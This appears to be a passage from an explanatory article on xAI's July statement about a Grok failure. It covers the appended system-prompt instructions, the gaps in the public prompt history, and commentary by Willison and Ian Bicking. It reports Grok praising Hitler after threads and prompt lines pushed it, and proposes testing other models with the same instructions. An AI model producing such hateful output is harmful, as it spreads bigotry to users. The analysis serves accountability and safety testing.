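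xAI's July statement is the most informative of the five. It gives the full set of instructions that the update had appended, and says that staff afterward simulated the threads that had triggered the failure.

The statement also revealed a gap in xAI's public prompt history. Willison noticed that the history did not include the line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Two days earlier, Willison had used that history to guess that the instructions about media bias and politically incorrect claims were to blame. The guess was sensible, but xAI's experiments pointed to different lines. Willison urged the company to update the history automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would not have caught the July instructions unless the history included the model's complete input, because other code had added those instructions.

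Publishing the instructions lets outsiders test part of the explanation. xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because a small prompt change can't push other models into Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt was responsible, the fact that it could have this effect suggested that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than other companies. Anyone can now give the same instructions and a hateful thread to several models and count the failures. If most of them also praise Hitler, the instructions are enough to explain what happened. If only Grok does, part of the fault is in the model and remains there after the instructions are deleted.
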